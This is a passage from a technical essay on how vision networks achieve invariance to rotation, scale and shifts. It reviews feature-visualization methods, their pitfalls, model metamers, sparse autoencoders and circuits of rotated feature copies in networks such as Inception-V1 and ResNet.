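Zeiler and Fergus base their claim that invariance increases with depth on these grids. The projections can also show what the patches have in common. For one channel in layer 5, the nine patches seemed unrelated, but the projections all showed the grass in the background.

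Zeiler and Fergus checked the projections by covering parts of three photographs with a grey square. The activity of the strongest layer 5 channel dropped when the square covered the region that appeared in its projection. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that region was the dog's face, and covering it changed the predicted label to "tennis ball" for some positions of the square. The test confirms that the projection marks the right region, but not that the details of the pattern inside it are right, since a plain copy of the region's pixels would also have passed.

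### How the pictures exposed aliasing

Zeiler and Fergus also used visualizations to improve AlexNet. AlexNet's first-layer filters had mostly very fine or very coarse patterns, with few in between, and projections from its second layer contained false patterns, which they attributed to aliasing from the first layer's stride of four. In their own network, they therefore reduced the first-layer filters from 11 by 11 to 7 by 7 and the stride to two, and the false patterns disappeared from the second layer.

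The top-5 error, the share of photographs whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses, fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%. The pictures did lead to a better design, but less aliasing may be only one of the reasons it was better. The new network also had full connections between channels in layers 3 to 5, where AlexNet has only some of them, and its smaller stride gave the first layer about four times as many positions.

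### What nine strong responses leave open

A grid of the nine photographs that score highest on a channel may not show whether the channel tolerates rotation. Suppose one channel gives 10 for an upright dog's face and 9 for a sideways one, while another gives 10 and 0. If at least nine photographs of upright faces score above 9.5 on each channel, both grids contain only upright faces, even though only the first channel tolerates a quarter turn. The nine images come from a set of 50,000 photographs in which sideways dogs are rare, so the grid mostly reflects what people photograph.

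Visualizations can also make a channel seem more invariant than it is. Nine dogs in different poses also differ in breed, lighting and background. The channel may respond to a nose that looks much the same in all nine patches, so the variety of poses is little evidence that it tolerates changes in pose. Testing that would require showing the same dog at different angles and recording the response to each.

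Patch size also complicates comparisons between layers. In AlexNet, a unit in the second convolutional layer depends on a patch of 51 by 51 pixels, and one in the fifth on a patch of 163 by 163, about ten times the area. Larger patches can differ in more ways, so the grids for later layers would probably look more varied even if their units were no more tolerant than those in earlier layers.

The switches add to the problem because they come from one photograph and put each piece of the pattern back where it was in that photograph. A projection therefore resembles its source regardless of what the channel has learned about layout. Zeiler and Fergus saw an effect of this dependence during training. The projection of a channel's strongest response sometimes changed suddenly because a different photograph now produced that response.

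### Does a deconvnet explain the unit or recover the image?

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that deconvnets mostly recover the input image. Their argument depends on how a method passes values backwards through a ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation, which produces pictures called saliency maps, blocks a value if the unit was inactive on the forward pass. A deconvnet instead blocks a value if it is negative on the backward pass, and guided backpropagation applies both rules (*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2016).

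| Forward, before the ReLU | Arriving from above | Backpropagation | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation can recover an image even from random filters. Suppose a patch has two pixels, (1,0), and there are four filters, (1,1), (1,−1), (−1,1) and (−1,−1). Only the first two respond positively to the patch, and they add up to (2,0), which is the patch at double strength. All four add up to (0,0). Adding only the active filters therefore recovers the patch, whatever the filters have learned.

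The deconvnet's rule does not use information about which filters were active, but max-pooling supplies it indirectly. The maximum in a window is usually positive, so the switches mostly lead back to active filters. In a small network with random weights, the deconvnet produced pure noise for a photograph of a cat, but the cat became recognizable when Nie and colleagues added max-pooling. In the much deeper VGG-16, also with random weights, the deconvnet recovered even fine details of the photograph. Since these networks were untrained, a clear projection is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

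In a trained VGG-16, the deconvnet's pictures hardly depended on the class from which the projection started. Nie and colleagues chose two random classes for each of 10,000 photographs and measured the distance between the two projections. The average distance was much larger for saliency maps than for deconvnets. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network labelled it "busby", a fur hat. This changed the saliency map greatly but hardly changed the deconvnet's picture.

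This is strong evidence against using deconvnets to explain why a network chose a class, but weaker evidence against the grids of nine, because those start from single units in convolutional layers. Nie and colleagues attribute the similar pictures for different classes to the fully connected layers, whose units all combine the convolutional features in much the same way. Pure image recovery also doesn't explain the grass channel, because it should have recovered the foreground objects too. A direct test would project two channels of the same layer from the same position in the same photograph and check whether the pictures differ.

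Zeiler and Fergus also tried backpropagation's rule for the ReLU, but report in a footnote to the published version of their paper that the pictures were much less clear. Nie and colleagues concluded from their analysis that the clearer pictures were less faithful.

### Curvature around the best image

Researchers can start from noise and adjust the pixels step by step to raise a unit's response, instead of searching a dataset. This produces one image that excites the unit strongly but gives no information about invariance. According to Zeiler and Fergus, Le and colleagues addressed this in 2010 by measuring how quickly the response falls when the best image changes slightly, extending an idea that Berkes and Wiskott published in 2006.

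Let x* be the best image, v a direction of change and ε a small step. At a peak the response f has no slope, so

f(x* + εv) ≈ f(x*) + ½ ε² vᵀHv,

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of f at x*. If the response near the peak is 10 − 5a² − 0.1b², then a step of one unit along a lowers it to 5, but the same step along b only lowers it to 9.9. The unit is nearly invariant along b.

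Zeiler and Fergus object that invariances in higher layers are too complex for such an approximation. Shifting an image illustrates the problem. A straight line in image space from a picture of a thin stripe to its shifted copy passes through pictures of two faint stripes, rather than pictures of one stripe at intermediate positions. The curvature at x* can therefore describe a very small shift, but not one larger than the stripe's width.

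### Optimized images with a diversity term

Another solution is to optimize several images at once, with a diversity term that favors differences between them. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did this in *Feature Visualization* (2017) for GoogLeNet, a convolutional network also called Inception-V1. A dog classifier should recognize both a close-up of a face and a wider view from the side, but ordinary optimization usually finds only one such image. With the diversity term, the optimized images show several kinds of input that a feature responds to.

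Cadena, Weis and colleagues developed a similar method specifically to find invariances in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018). Their motivating example is a complex cell in the visual cortex, which responds to stripes of one orientation and width, wherever the stripes lie. A standard model of such a cell adds the squares of two filter responses, cos φ and sin φ, where φ is the phase, or the position of the stripes within one period. The sum is 1 for every φ.

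Real cells are only approximately invariant. Cadena and colleagues simulated one whose response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every phase but had a single best phase. Four of six ordinary optimizations ended at that phase, so the cell looked selective for the position of the stripes. To avoid this, they optimize a batch of images to maximize

(sum of the responses) + α (how natural the images look) + λ (smallest distance between any two images).

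The third term uses the smallest distance because the average can be high even when some images are duplicates. If three of six images have a phase of 0° and the other three have a phase of 180°, the average difference in phase is 108°, the same as for six evenly spaced phases. The smallest difference is 0° in the first case and 60° in the second. With this term, the six images for the simulated cell spread evenly over all phases.

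Cadena and colleagues applied the method to the early and middle layers of VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They used the largest λ that kept the average response above 90% of its maximum. In one layer of 256 channels, this increased the smallest distance between images by a factor of 2 to 100. Units in a network with random weights allowed much less variety, so training produced most of this tolerance.

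Two units from that layer show how much invariance can differ between units. One responds to a dark grid on a brighter background. The position and orientation of the grid lines don't matter, but their spacing does. The other responds to a round shape of any size or colour, but only in the lower half of its receptive field. So a network that handles resizing better than rotation overall can still contain features that handle rotation better than resizing.

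The evidence is stronger for tolerance of position than for tolerance of rotation. To test tolerance of position, Cadena and colleagues created a texture twice as wide as the receptive field and measured the average response to all crops of it. Texture units such as the grid detector kept responding strongly, but shape units did not. They judged the grid unit's tolerance of rotation only by looking at the images. They could have checked it simply by rotating the grid in small steps and recording the response.

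ResNet-50 had almost no phase-invariant units in its early layers, although it was trained on the same photographs as VGG-19 and was about as accurate. This invariance therefore depends on the architecture and is not necessary for recognizing objects.

Many visualizations maximize the average response of a whole channel instead of a single unit. Since the channel applies the same filter everywhere, the optimized image repeats the pattern throughout. Cadena and colleagues point out that such an image is shift-invariant by construction. It can also hide the shape a unit prefers. For example, one unit responded to a circular pattern with rays, but the image optimized for larger areas looked like a field of slanted edges.

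### Do synthetic images help people predict responses?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well optimized images help people predict what excites a channel of Inception-V1. Participants saw reference images that excite one channel most and others that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images optimized with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

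The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, where chance was 50%. With photographs, they were correct 92% of the time and answered 3.7 seconds faster on average. Without reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment with 23 participants varied the number of reference images.

| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
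| One that excites the channel most | 73% | 64% |
| Nine that excite it most and nine that excite it least | 91% | 72% |

Experts did no better than other people. Channels that looked especially easy to interpret gave only slightly better results than random ones, so carefully chosen examples are not the main reason synthetic images work.

Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test also uses photographs, but Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how a network handles natural pictures. For that purpose, the results support grids of photographs like those of Zeiler and Fergus, and they show that a single image isn't enough. But the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses, so the experiment didn't test anything like predicting how far a response falls when a dog is tilted by 30°, which is much harder than telling a picture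 of a dog from a picture of a car.

### Misleading feature visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's visualizations can be changed almost at will without changing how it handles photographs. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to doughnuts. They trained a detector E that gives 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and combined the three in a new unit:

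A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

with a very large constant k. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During optimization the image is synthetic, so E is 0 and A equals D. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualization shows a doughnut.

When Geirhos and colleagues replaced all the visualizations in the last layer of Inception-V1 this way, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method, which needs no detector, made all 512 visualizations in one layer of ResNet-50 look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

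Ordinary networks contain no such tricks, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified Inception-V1. They created a synthetic image for each class and compared the network's responses to it, in every layer, with its responses to photographs of that class. A score of 1 meant that the responses were as similar as those to two photographs of the same class, and 0 meant that they were as similar as those to photographs of different classes. The score was near 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third.

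Some difference is harmless in the earliest layers, where a synthetic image may have unusual colours and textures, but it is more of a problem in middle layers, whose units respond to parts of objects. The test covers only visualizations of the last layer, so results for middle layers could be better or worse.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing which images give a unit its highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses, is not enough to determine how it responds to any other image. This holds for neural networks in general and even for much simpler functions. The problem with invariance is a specific case of this. Suppose that one unit responds to an upright face with 10 and stays within 1% of that value at every angle, while another also responds with 10 but drops to zero once the face is rotated past 20°. If the upright face is the image that both units respond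 to most strongly, their visualizations are identical.

The proof concerns worst-case guarantees. Borowski's participants did predict responses well above chance from synthetic images, so these images contain useful information about real units. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualizations are useful for exploring a network, but recommend against using them to confirm a hypothesis. They also recommend combining visualizations with dataset photographs, but note that others have manipulated the choice of top photographs too.

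### Reconstructing an image from a layer's features

The methods so far examine one unit or channel. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, instead asked which images share a layer's entire feature vector. They start from noise and adjust the image x to minimize

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖² / ‖f(x₀)‖² + R(x),

where x₀ is the original photograph and R penalizes extreme pixel values and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Unlike a deconvnet, this method uses no switches, so all information about x₀ comes from the feature vector. Repeating it from different noise gives several images that the layer can hardly tell apart, and the differences between them reveal its invariances.

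In a close copy of AlexNet, reconstructions from all convolutional layers still looked like the photograph, though they were blurrier for deeper layers. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers had similar parts in a different arrangement. For a photograph of a flamingo, those from the last two layers contained several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. This agrees with the tolerance of shifts and scaling found by other methods. Mahendran and Vedaldi don't mention copies in different orientations. A network trained on upright birds might well be less tolerant of rotation, but a few pictures are weak evidence for that.

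The penalty R affects how the reconstructions look. For the last layer before the softmax, a strong penalty gave recognizable pictures, with an average error of 8.5% of the typical distance between the features of different photographs. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, the error fell to 5.3%, but the pictures hardly resembled anything natural. Many unnatural images therefore match the features at least as well as the flamingos do, and the flamingos appear because the penalty favours smooth pictures.

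Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to reconstruct photographs from features. It recovered colours and rough outlines from high layers, and even from the class probabilities. So some information about where things are survives to the output, even if the predicted label doesn't depend on it. But the second network also learns what photographs usually look like, and can fill in details that aren't in the features.

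### Model metamers

*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) uses a method without a penalty that favors natural-looking pictures. A model metamer is an image made from noise so that its features in one layer of a network nearly match those of a photograph. All later layers and the label then match as well.

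Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and its features matched the photograph's far better than the features of two random photographs match each other. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories, where guessing is right 6% of the time. If a network ignored only what people also ignore when recognizing objects, people should recognize its metamers.

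People could mostly recognize metamers from early layers, which look much like the original images. Recognition declined with depth and was near chance for the last layers in all ten standard vision networks, including five trained on larger datasets. Many metamers from the last layers look like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, as did networks trained on stylized pictures. Networks trained on stylized pictures rely less on texture, so a preference for texture doesn't explain the result.

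A network can have a great deal of invariance and still lack the useful kinds, so it can ignore the difference between a dog and noise yet change its label when an image shifts by one pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and layer 7 of Zeiler and Fergus's network has 4,096, so there must be at least 146,432 independent directions in which a tiny change to the pixels has almost no effect on that layer. Those directions need not include shifts or rotations.

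Much of this invariance is peculiar to a single network. Other networks usually failed to recognize late-layer metamers too, and the metamers they did recognize tended to be the ones that people recognized. Two changes to the networks helped:

- Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it, made late-layer metamers more recognizable, though still less so than photographs.
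- An AlexNet modified to reduce aliasing had much more recognizable metamers in its middle layers, but hardly in its last ones.

Adding a smoothness penalty like Mahendran and Vedaldi's while generating the metamers also made them easier to recognize, but less so than adversarial training did. The recognizable flamingos therefore make a network's invariances look more like ours than they are.

Metamers are only a sample of the matching images, and the search may find some kinds more easily than others. Two papers from 2025 show how much the results depend on the search method. One of them, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, switches between several networks every few steps of the search, so that the image has to match the photograph in all of them. Late-layer metamers for single networks remained unrecognizable, but some for groups of networks looked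 natural. This supports the view that noise-like metamers come from peculiarities of individual networks.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) searches without gradients for images that differ as much as possible from a photograph while preserving a unit's response. At every depth, these images were farther from the photograph than metamers were. For late layers of standard networks, other networks recognized these images much more often than they recognized metamers. So the choice of search method can determine whether the changes found for the same layer are mostly noise or are large but leave the object recognizable.

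### Directions instead of single units

Recent work often visualizes directions in a layer's feature space instead of single units, partly because many units respond to several unrelated things. If a unit responds to both dogs' faces and the fronts of cars, the nine images that activate it most strongly will be very varied, but this variety doesn't come from tolerance of shifts or rotation. According to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a common hypothesis is that networks have many more features than units and store them as nearly perpendicular directions, of which only a few are active at a time.

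A direction can be invariant even if no single unit is. For example, reversing the row of pixels swaps the maxima of the two edge filters in the first section but doesn't change their sum. Visualizing the filters one at a time would miss this invariant feature.

Researchers look for such directions with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express a feature vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses them to compare how well people understand the features of large vision models. Its participants still see an optimized image for each feature.

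Grids of top images need adjustment for vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that features in early layers often respond to only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the whole image reveals little about them. Showing the patches that produce the strongest responses worked better. Zeiler and Fergus similarly showed patches next to their projections. But these patches are limited to the images in the dataset, so researchers still have to rotate an image and measure the response along a direction to find out whether that direction is invariant to rotation.

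## How do networks combine rotated and scaled copies of a feature?

Networks often learn several copies of one feature, each for a different angle or size, and later layers add the copies together. If a channel gives equal weight to copies rotated by evenly spaced angles, its response stays roughly the same when the image rotates. Researchers have found many families of rotated copies in early layers, mostly in one network, Inception-V1. Mirrored pairs are more common in its middle layers. Copies for different sizes usually lie in different layers. In one residual network, some channels seem to add a small copy to a large one, but the evidence is weak.

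### Families of copies

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, examined Inception-V1 channel by channel and found that many channels are transformed versions of one another. The best-known family is a set of ten curve detectors, each responding most strongly to curves at a different angle.

Olah and colleagues describe a test for rotated copies of a feature. Researchers take images that excite one curve detector, rotate them step by step and record how the other detectors respond. As the curve turns away from the first detector's preferred angle, that detector's response fades and the next one's rises, and so on around the circle.

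Some families cover less than a full circle. A line looks the same when rotated by 180°, so line detectors repeat after that angle, and detectors for cross-hatched textures repeat after 90°. Other families lack some expected copies.

Copies of different sizes usually appear in different layers. Inception-V1 has detectors for small circles in its early layers and for large ones in later layers. One likely reason is that receptive fields grow with depth. A rotated curve fits into the same patch of the picture as the original, but a circle twice as wide needs a larger patch.

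In the middle layers, rotated copies become less prominent and mirrored pairs become common, such as one detector for left-facing dog snouts and another for right-facing ones. This is probably because the training photographs are upright, which is also the likely reason for AlexNet's flip-invariant channels.

### Why separate copies?

The ReLU makes it difficult for a layer to encode rotation in other ways, such as mixing all its channels a little as the picture turns. Bökman and Kahl (2023) show in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* that if an invertible linear map describes the effect of a transformation both before and after a ReLU, the map can only reorder the responses and multiply them by positive factors.

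Suppose a transformation changes the responses (a, b) into (a + b, b). Applying it to (2, −1) gives (1, −1), which the ReLU then turns into (1, 0). Applying the ReLU first gives (2, 0), which the transformation leaves unchanged. The results differ, so this kind of mixing is not compatible with the ReLU. Swapping the two responses is compatible, because the result is the same whether the ReLU sets the negative number to zero before or after the swap.

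In a layer that meets this condition, each channel must therefore have a partner that responds to the transformed picture as the channel does to the original. A symmetric channel can be its own partner. But a network can be invariant as a whole without such layers. Bökman and Kahl give the example of pictures that always contain an important feature in several orientations at once, so that the network needs to detect it in only one.

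### Adding up four copies

Suppose a layer has four curve detectors with preferred angles of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and the picture contains a curve at 15°. The 0° detector is 15° off and responds with 0.9. The 90° detector is 75° off and responds with 0.2.

| Picture turned by | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 30° | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
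| 90° | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.1 |

A quarter turn moves every response one place to the right, so the four copies are equivariant. A channel in the next layer that adds the four responses with equal weights receives 1.1 before and after the turn, and is therefore invariant to quarter turns. It does not carry information about the curve's angle.

The sum may differ at the angles in between. After the curve turns 30°, it is 45° away from both the first and second detectors. If each responds with 0.55, the sum stays at 1.1. It drops to 0.8 if the detectors are narrower and each responds with 0.4, and rises to 1.4 if they are broader and each responds with 0.7.

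More copies make the sum steadier. Let r(δ) be a detector's response to a curve that is δ away from its preferred angle, and assume that it depends only on the size of δ. Then r is a sum of waves,

r(δ) = c₀ + c₁ cos δ + c₂ cos 2δ + c₃ cos 3δ + …

If we add N evenly spaced copies, most of the waves cancel. For a curve at angle θ, the sum is

N (c₀ + c_N cos Nθ + c_2N cos 2Nθ + …).

With four evenly spaced rotated copies, the summed response varies with the input's angle only through components that repeat a multiple of four times per turn. With 16 copies, only components that repeat at least 16 times per turn can affect the sum, and a smooth response contains little of those. The next table assumes that each detector's response is cos δ, where δ is the angle between the input and the detector's preferred angle, and zero when δ exceeds 90°.

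| Copies | Lowest sum | Highest sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 41% |
| 8 | 2.41 | 2.61 | 8% |
| 16 | 5.03 | 5.13 | 2% |

The cancellation also requires even spacing and identical copies. If one copy is missing, the sum dips whenever the curve points in that direction.

### Circuits that create and use the copies

The weights between two layers show how a network creates rotated and scaled copies of a feature and how it uses them. Olah and colleagues sort the circuits by whether the channels on each side are invariant or equivariant.

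High-low frequency detectors are an example of rotated copies that arise from nearly invariant features. They respond to fine texture on one side and smooth or blurred areas on the other, such as the boundary between a hummingbird in focus and a blurred background. Schubert, Voss and colleagues found 15 of them in the fourth layer of Inception-V1, which together cover the full 360 degrees (*High-Low Frequency Detectors*, 2021).

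When Schubert and colleagues decomposed the weights into these detectors, they found the same two groups of channels behind all of them. One group responds to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, both mostly regardless of angle. A detector's preferred angle therefore comes from where its weights are positive and negative. In simplified form, one detector computes

(fine on the left − fine on the right) + (coarse on the right − coarse on the left).

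If the left half of the input is fine and the right half is coarse, with responses of 1 and 0, the result is 2. Rotating the input by 180 degrees changes the result to −2, which the ReLU sets to zero, while the detector with the opposite arrangement now gives 2.

The reverse kind of circuit turns rotated copies into an invariant feature. For example, some channels are rotated copies that each detect a change from green to purple in a different direction. A green spot on a purple background changes to purple towards the right at its right edge, upwards at its top edge, and likewise outwards all the way around. A later channel can therefore detect the spot by combining a different copy on each side of it. Other channels combine curve detectors in the same way to detect circles. Small curves form small circles in one layer, and large curves form large circles in a later one.

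These channels are invariant to rotation because the spot and the circle are symmetric, so such a circuit doesn't help a network recognize a dog lying on its side. By contrast, the circuit for dogs' heads combines a detector for left-facing heads with one for right-facing heads, producing a channel that responds to both. Usually only one of the two detectors is active. None of the circuits that Olah and colleagues present combines rotated copies of a whole object in this way, which fits the finding that networks trained on upright photographs tolerate rotation poorly.

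Some circuits give only partial invariance. Schubert and colleagues found that detectors for vertical object boundaries give similar weights to high-low frequency detectors with fine detail on the left and those with fine detail on the right. The boundary detectors therefore respond about equally whichever side has the finer detail, but they respond only to vertical boundaries.

In the third kind of circuit, both layers contain rotated copies. Each later curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors for the same angle and negative weights from those for the opposite angle. With the same four copies and weights of 1 for the same angle and −0.5 for the opposite one, the responses (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) give (0.9, 0.2, −0.45, −0.1), which becomes (0.9, 0.2, 0, 0) after the ReLU. A quarter turn changes both the input and the output to (0, 0.9, 0.2, 0), so the later copies shift in the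 same way as the earlier ones.

This works because the weight depends only on the angle between the two detectors. If T rotates a feature, the rule is

W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

The 16 weights between four early and four later copies then have at most four different values. In a real network, each weight is a small grid covering several positions, and the grid must rotate too. Group-equivariant networks enforce this rule by design, whereas Inception-V1 learned it approximately.

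In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of curve detectors by hand-building a network on the same principles. Its curve detectors responded much like the learned ones to synthetic curves of many angles and radii. This shows that the principles are enough to produce such detectors, at least for clean drawn curves.

### Adding a small copy to a large one

Residual networks can combine small and large copies of a feature from different layers, because each block adds its input to the output of its own convolutions. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2025) looks for channels in which the input carries the small copy and the convolutions supply the large one.

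For each channel, Longon optimized one synthetic image to excite the block's input and another to excite the result of its convolutions. A channel counts as scale-invariant if it meets two criteria:

- Enlarging the input's preferred image to twice its size increases the response of the convolutions.
- After the addition, the channel responds about equally to both preferred images, with a ratio between 2/3 and 3/2.

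| Block | Channels that pass | Share of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 6 | 9% |
| 2.0 | 2 | 2% |
| 2.1 | 23 | 18% |
| 3.1 | 46 | 18% |

No channel passed in the other three blocks tested. The channels that passed include detectors for spotted textures and for cylinders at particular angles, and their preferred images often look like the same pattern in two sizes.

The criteria are easy to satisfy, though. Any increase, however small, satisfies the first, and a channel that responds equally to two unrelated patterns also satisfies the second. One could estimate the number of false matches by pairing one channel's input with another channel's convolutions and counting how many pairs satisfy the criteria.

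An earlier version of the work, *Interpreting the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (Longon, 2024), had a third criterion, that shrinking the large pattern should increase the input's response. Longon also repeated the test with the nine photographs that excited each channel most. Some channels passed both versions, but Longon still expected false positives. The 2025 criteria use only synthetic images, which may excite a channel in ways that photographs don't.

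To test whether these channels help the network recognize enlarged objects, Longon then replaced each channel's responses with their average, which removed the information it carried, and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs enlarged by cropping away 10% to 50% of their width and height. For comparison, Longon did the same, in ten trials per block, to an equal number of channels chosen at random from those that had failed the criteria.

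Disabling the scale-invariant channels did relatively more damage on enlarged photographs than on normal ones. The effect was small but held at every enlargement in both blocks tested (2.1 and 3.1).

The choice of random channels could account for part of it. Some channels matter more than others at any size, so Longon kept only random sets that did at least as much damage on normal photographs as the scale-invariant channels, or nearly as much in block 3.1. Damage at one size doesn't perfectly predict damage at another, so sets chosen for the damage they do at normal size will tend to do somewhat less at other sizes. This makes the scale-invariant channels look more important at those sizes. Choosing the random sets by their average damage over all sizes would reduce this bias.

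Even if the mechanism is real, two copies respond strongly to only two sizes. A pattern of intermediate size could excite both copies weakly, and the sum of their responses would then dip, as it does between two preferred angles. The criteria involve only the two preferred images, so they would not detect this dip.

### Finding copies that no single channel shows

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on Inception-V1's early layers to find features spread over several channels. Some of the learned directions matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves at angles where no single channel did. So the layer as a whole represents at least some of the angles missing from the family of single-channel curve detectors.

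One channel that responds to curves at two very different angles split mainly into a detector for each angle and a weaker one for both. When Gorton increased the penalty that keeps the number of active directions low, the detector for both angles weakened and the single-angle detectors strengthened. This suggests that the channel represents two separate features. Gorton describes the work as an early report of examples and did not test how typical they are.

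A second method searches for rotated copies directly. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) rotated each ImageNet picture to 16 angles, 22.5° apart, with and without a mirror flip, and recorded how Inception-V1's fifth layer responded at corresponding points in all 32 versions. A group crosscoder learns to predict the responses to all 32 versions from the responses to the original picture alone. Each feature it learns therefore has 32 blocks of numbers, one for each version.

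The blocks reveal a feature's symmetry. For a curve detector, they match again only after a full turn, but for a line detector they match after 180°. To find copies, Gorton compared features i and j using

S_ij = max over g of cos(fᵢ, g·fⱼ),

where f is a feature's full list of blocks and g reorders the blocks as a rotation or flip would. Two detectors for the same curve at different angles then score close to 1. The features formed clearer groups than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and most groups matched families that researchers had previously identified by hand. This reduces the role of hand-picking, but Gorton identified the groups by eye, in one layer of one network.

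The copies may not be separate features. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used a method that learns groups of directions instead of single ones. In Inception-V1, one group stayed active for curves at every angle. As a synthetic curve turned through a full circle, the group's contribution to the layer traced a closed loop. On this view, the curve channels and Gorton's directions each capture a small part of one continuous code for angle.

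Fel and colleagues also broke the loop down into waves. The wave that repeats once per turn accounts for 59% of the variance, the one that repeats twice for 18%, and the one that repeats three times for 12%. Adding four exact, evenly spaced copies would cancel all three, so only part of the remaining 11% would make the sum waver. But a narrowly tuned detector can give more weight to the faster waves, so the sum could waver more than expected from these percentages.

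In *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Erdogan and Lucic (2025) use one learned linear map to describe how a quarter turn of the picture affects a whole layer. The table compares how much of the variance in the rotated picture's features is explained by this map and by assuming that rotation changes nothing.

| Network and pictures | Assuming no change | Learned map |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, simple shapes | 18% | 99% |
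| Vision transformer, simple shapes | 95% | 98% |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional), galaxies | 91% | 94% |
| DinoBloom (vision transformer), blood cells | 78% | 88% |

The map accounts for almost all of the change that rotation causes in the small network, but only about half of it for blood cells. The map can mix channels freely, so a good fit shows that the layer is equivariant but not that it contains rotated copies. Building this structure into a sparse autoencoder made its features more useful for classification than those of the other methods tested, including group crosscoders.

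Vision transformers also learn rotated copies of a feature. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports curve detectors in the second layer of a transformer trained with labels. Each detector prefers one angle, and together they cover all angles. Such families can therefore form without convolution.

### How common are the copies?

The circuits above are favourable examples. Olah and colleagues chose the four detectors in their curve circuit for their even spacing and clean weights, and they acknowledge that a copy may have slightly different connections from the rest of its family. They report some equivariance in every network they studied that was trained on natural photographs, but they don't say what share of channels belong to a family. Schubert and colleagues did find similar high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, at about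 the same relative depth.

To check whether they had correctly identified the families of rotated features in Inception-V1, Olah and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet in which half of the channels had 16 built-in rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. If they had, the built-in copies should form similar families. The new network learned detectors for curves, object boundaries, sharp bumps and parting fur, much like those in Inception-V1.

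This prediction could have failed, so its success supports the researchers' reading of the features. It doesn't show how often ordinary networks form copies, because the design forced this network to have them. The researchers also judged the resemblance by eye, and the network's accuracy was very poor.

Measuring all channels avoids relying on hand-picked examples. In small networks trained on digits, Bruintjes and colleagues found much higher equivariance than invariance to rotation up to the middle layers, which suggests that the networks learn rotated copies of features. Bökman and Kahl devised a test for mirrored copies that covers every convolutional layer at once. They flip all the filters of a trained network from left to right, reorder the flipped network's channels to match the original as closely as possible, and average the weights of the two networks. If every filter is symmetric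 or has a mirrored partner, the averaged network should work as well as the original. Otherwise, the averaging combines filters that don't match, and accuracy falls.

| Training of ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Original accuracy | Accuracy after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Older standard recipe | 76.1% | 72.5% |
| Newer standard recipe | 80.3% | 75.9% |
| Older recipe with a penalty for changes under flips | 75.4% | 74.5% |
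| DINO (no labels) | 75.3% | 62.4% |

For comparison, averaging two separately trained ResNet-50 networks lowers accuracy by about 20 percentage points, even after matching their channels. The standard networks lose about four, so most of their important filters probably have close partners or are symmetric. Part of the loss comes from the mismatch between stride and picture width that Edixhoven and colleagues described, which means that flipping the filters alone lowers the older network's accuracy to 74.6%.

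DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, also trains on flipped pictures, yet its network loses 13 points. Bökman and Kahl don't explain why. The matching method sometimes misses partners even in networks that have them by design, so a large loss is weaker evidence that partners are absent than a small loss is that they exist. Bökman and Kahl tested only left-right flips, which training usually includes, so the results don't show how many channels have rotated or resized partners.
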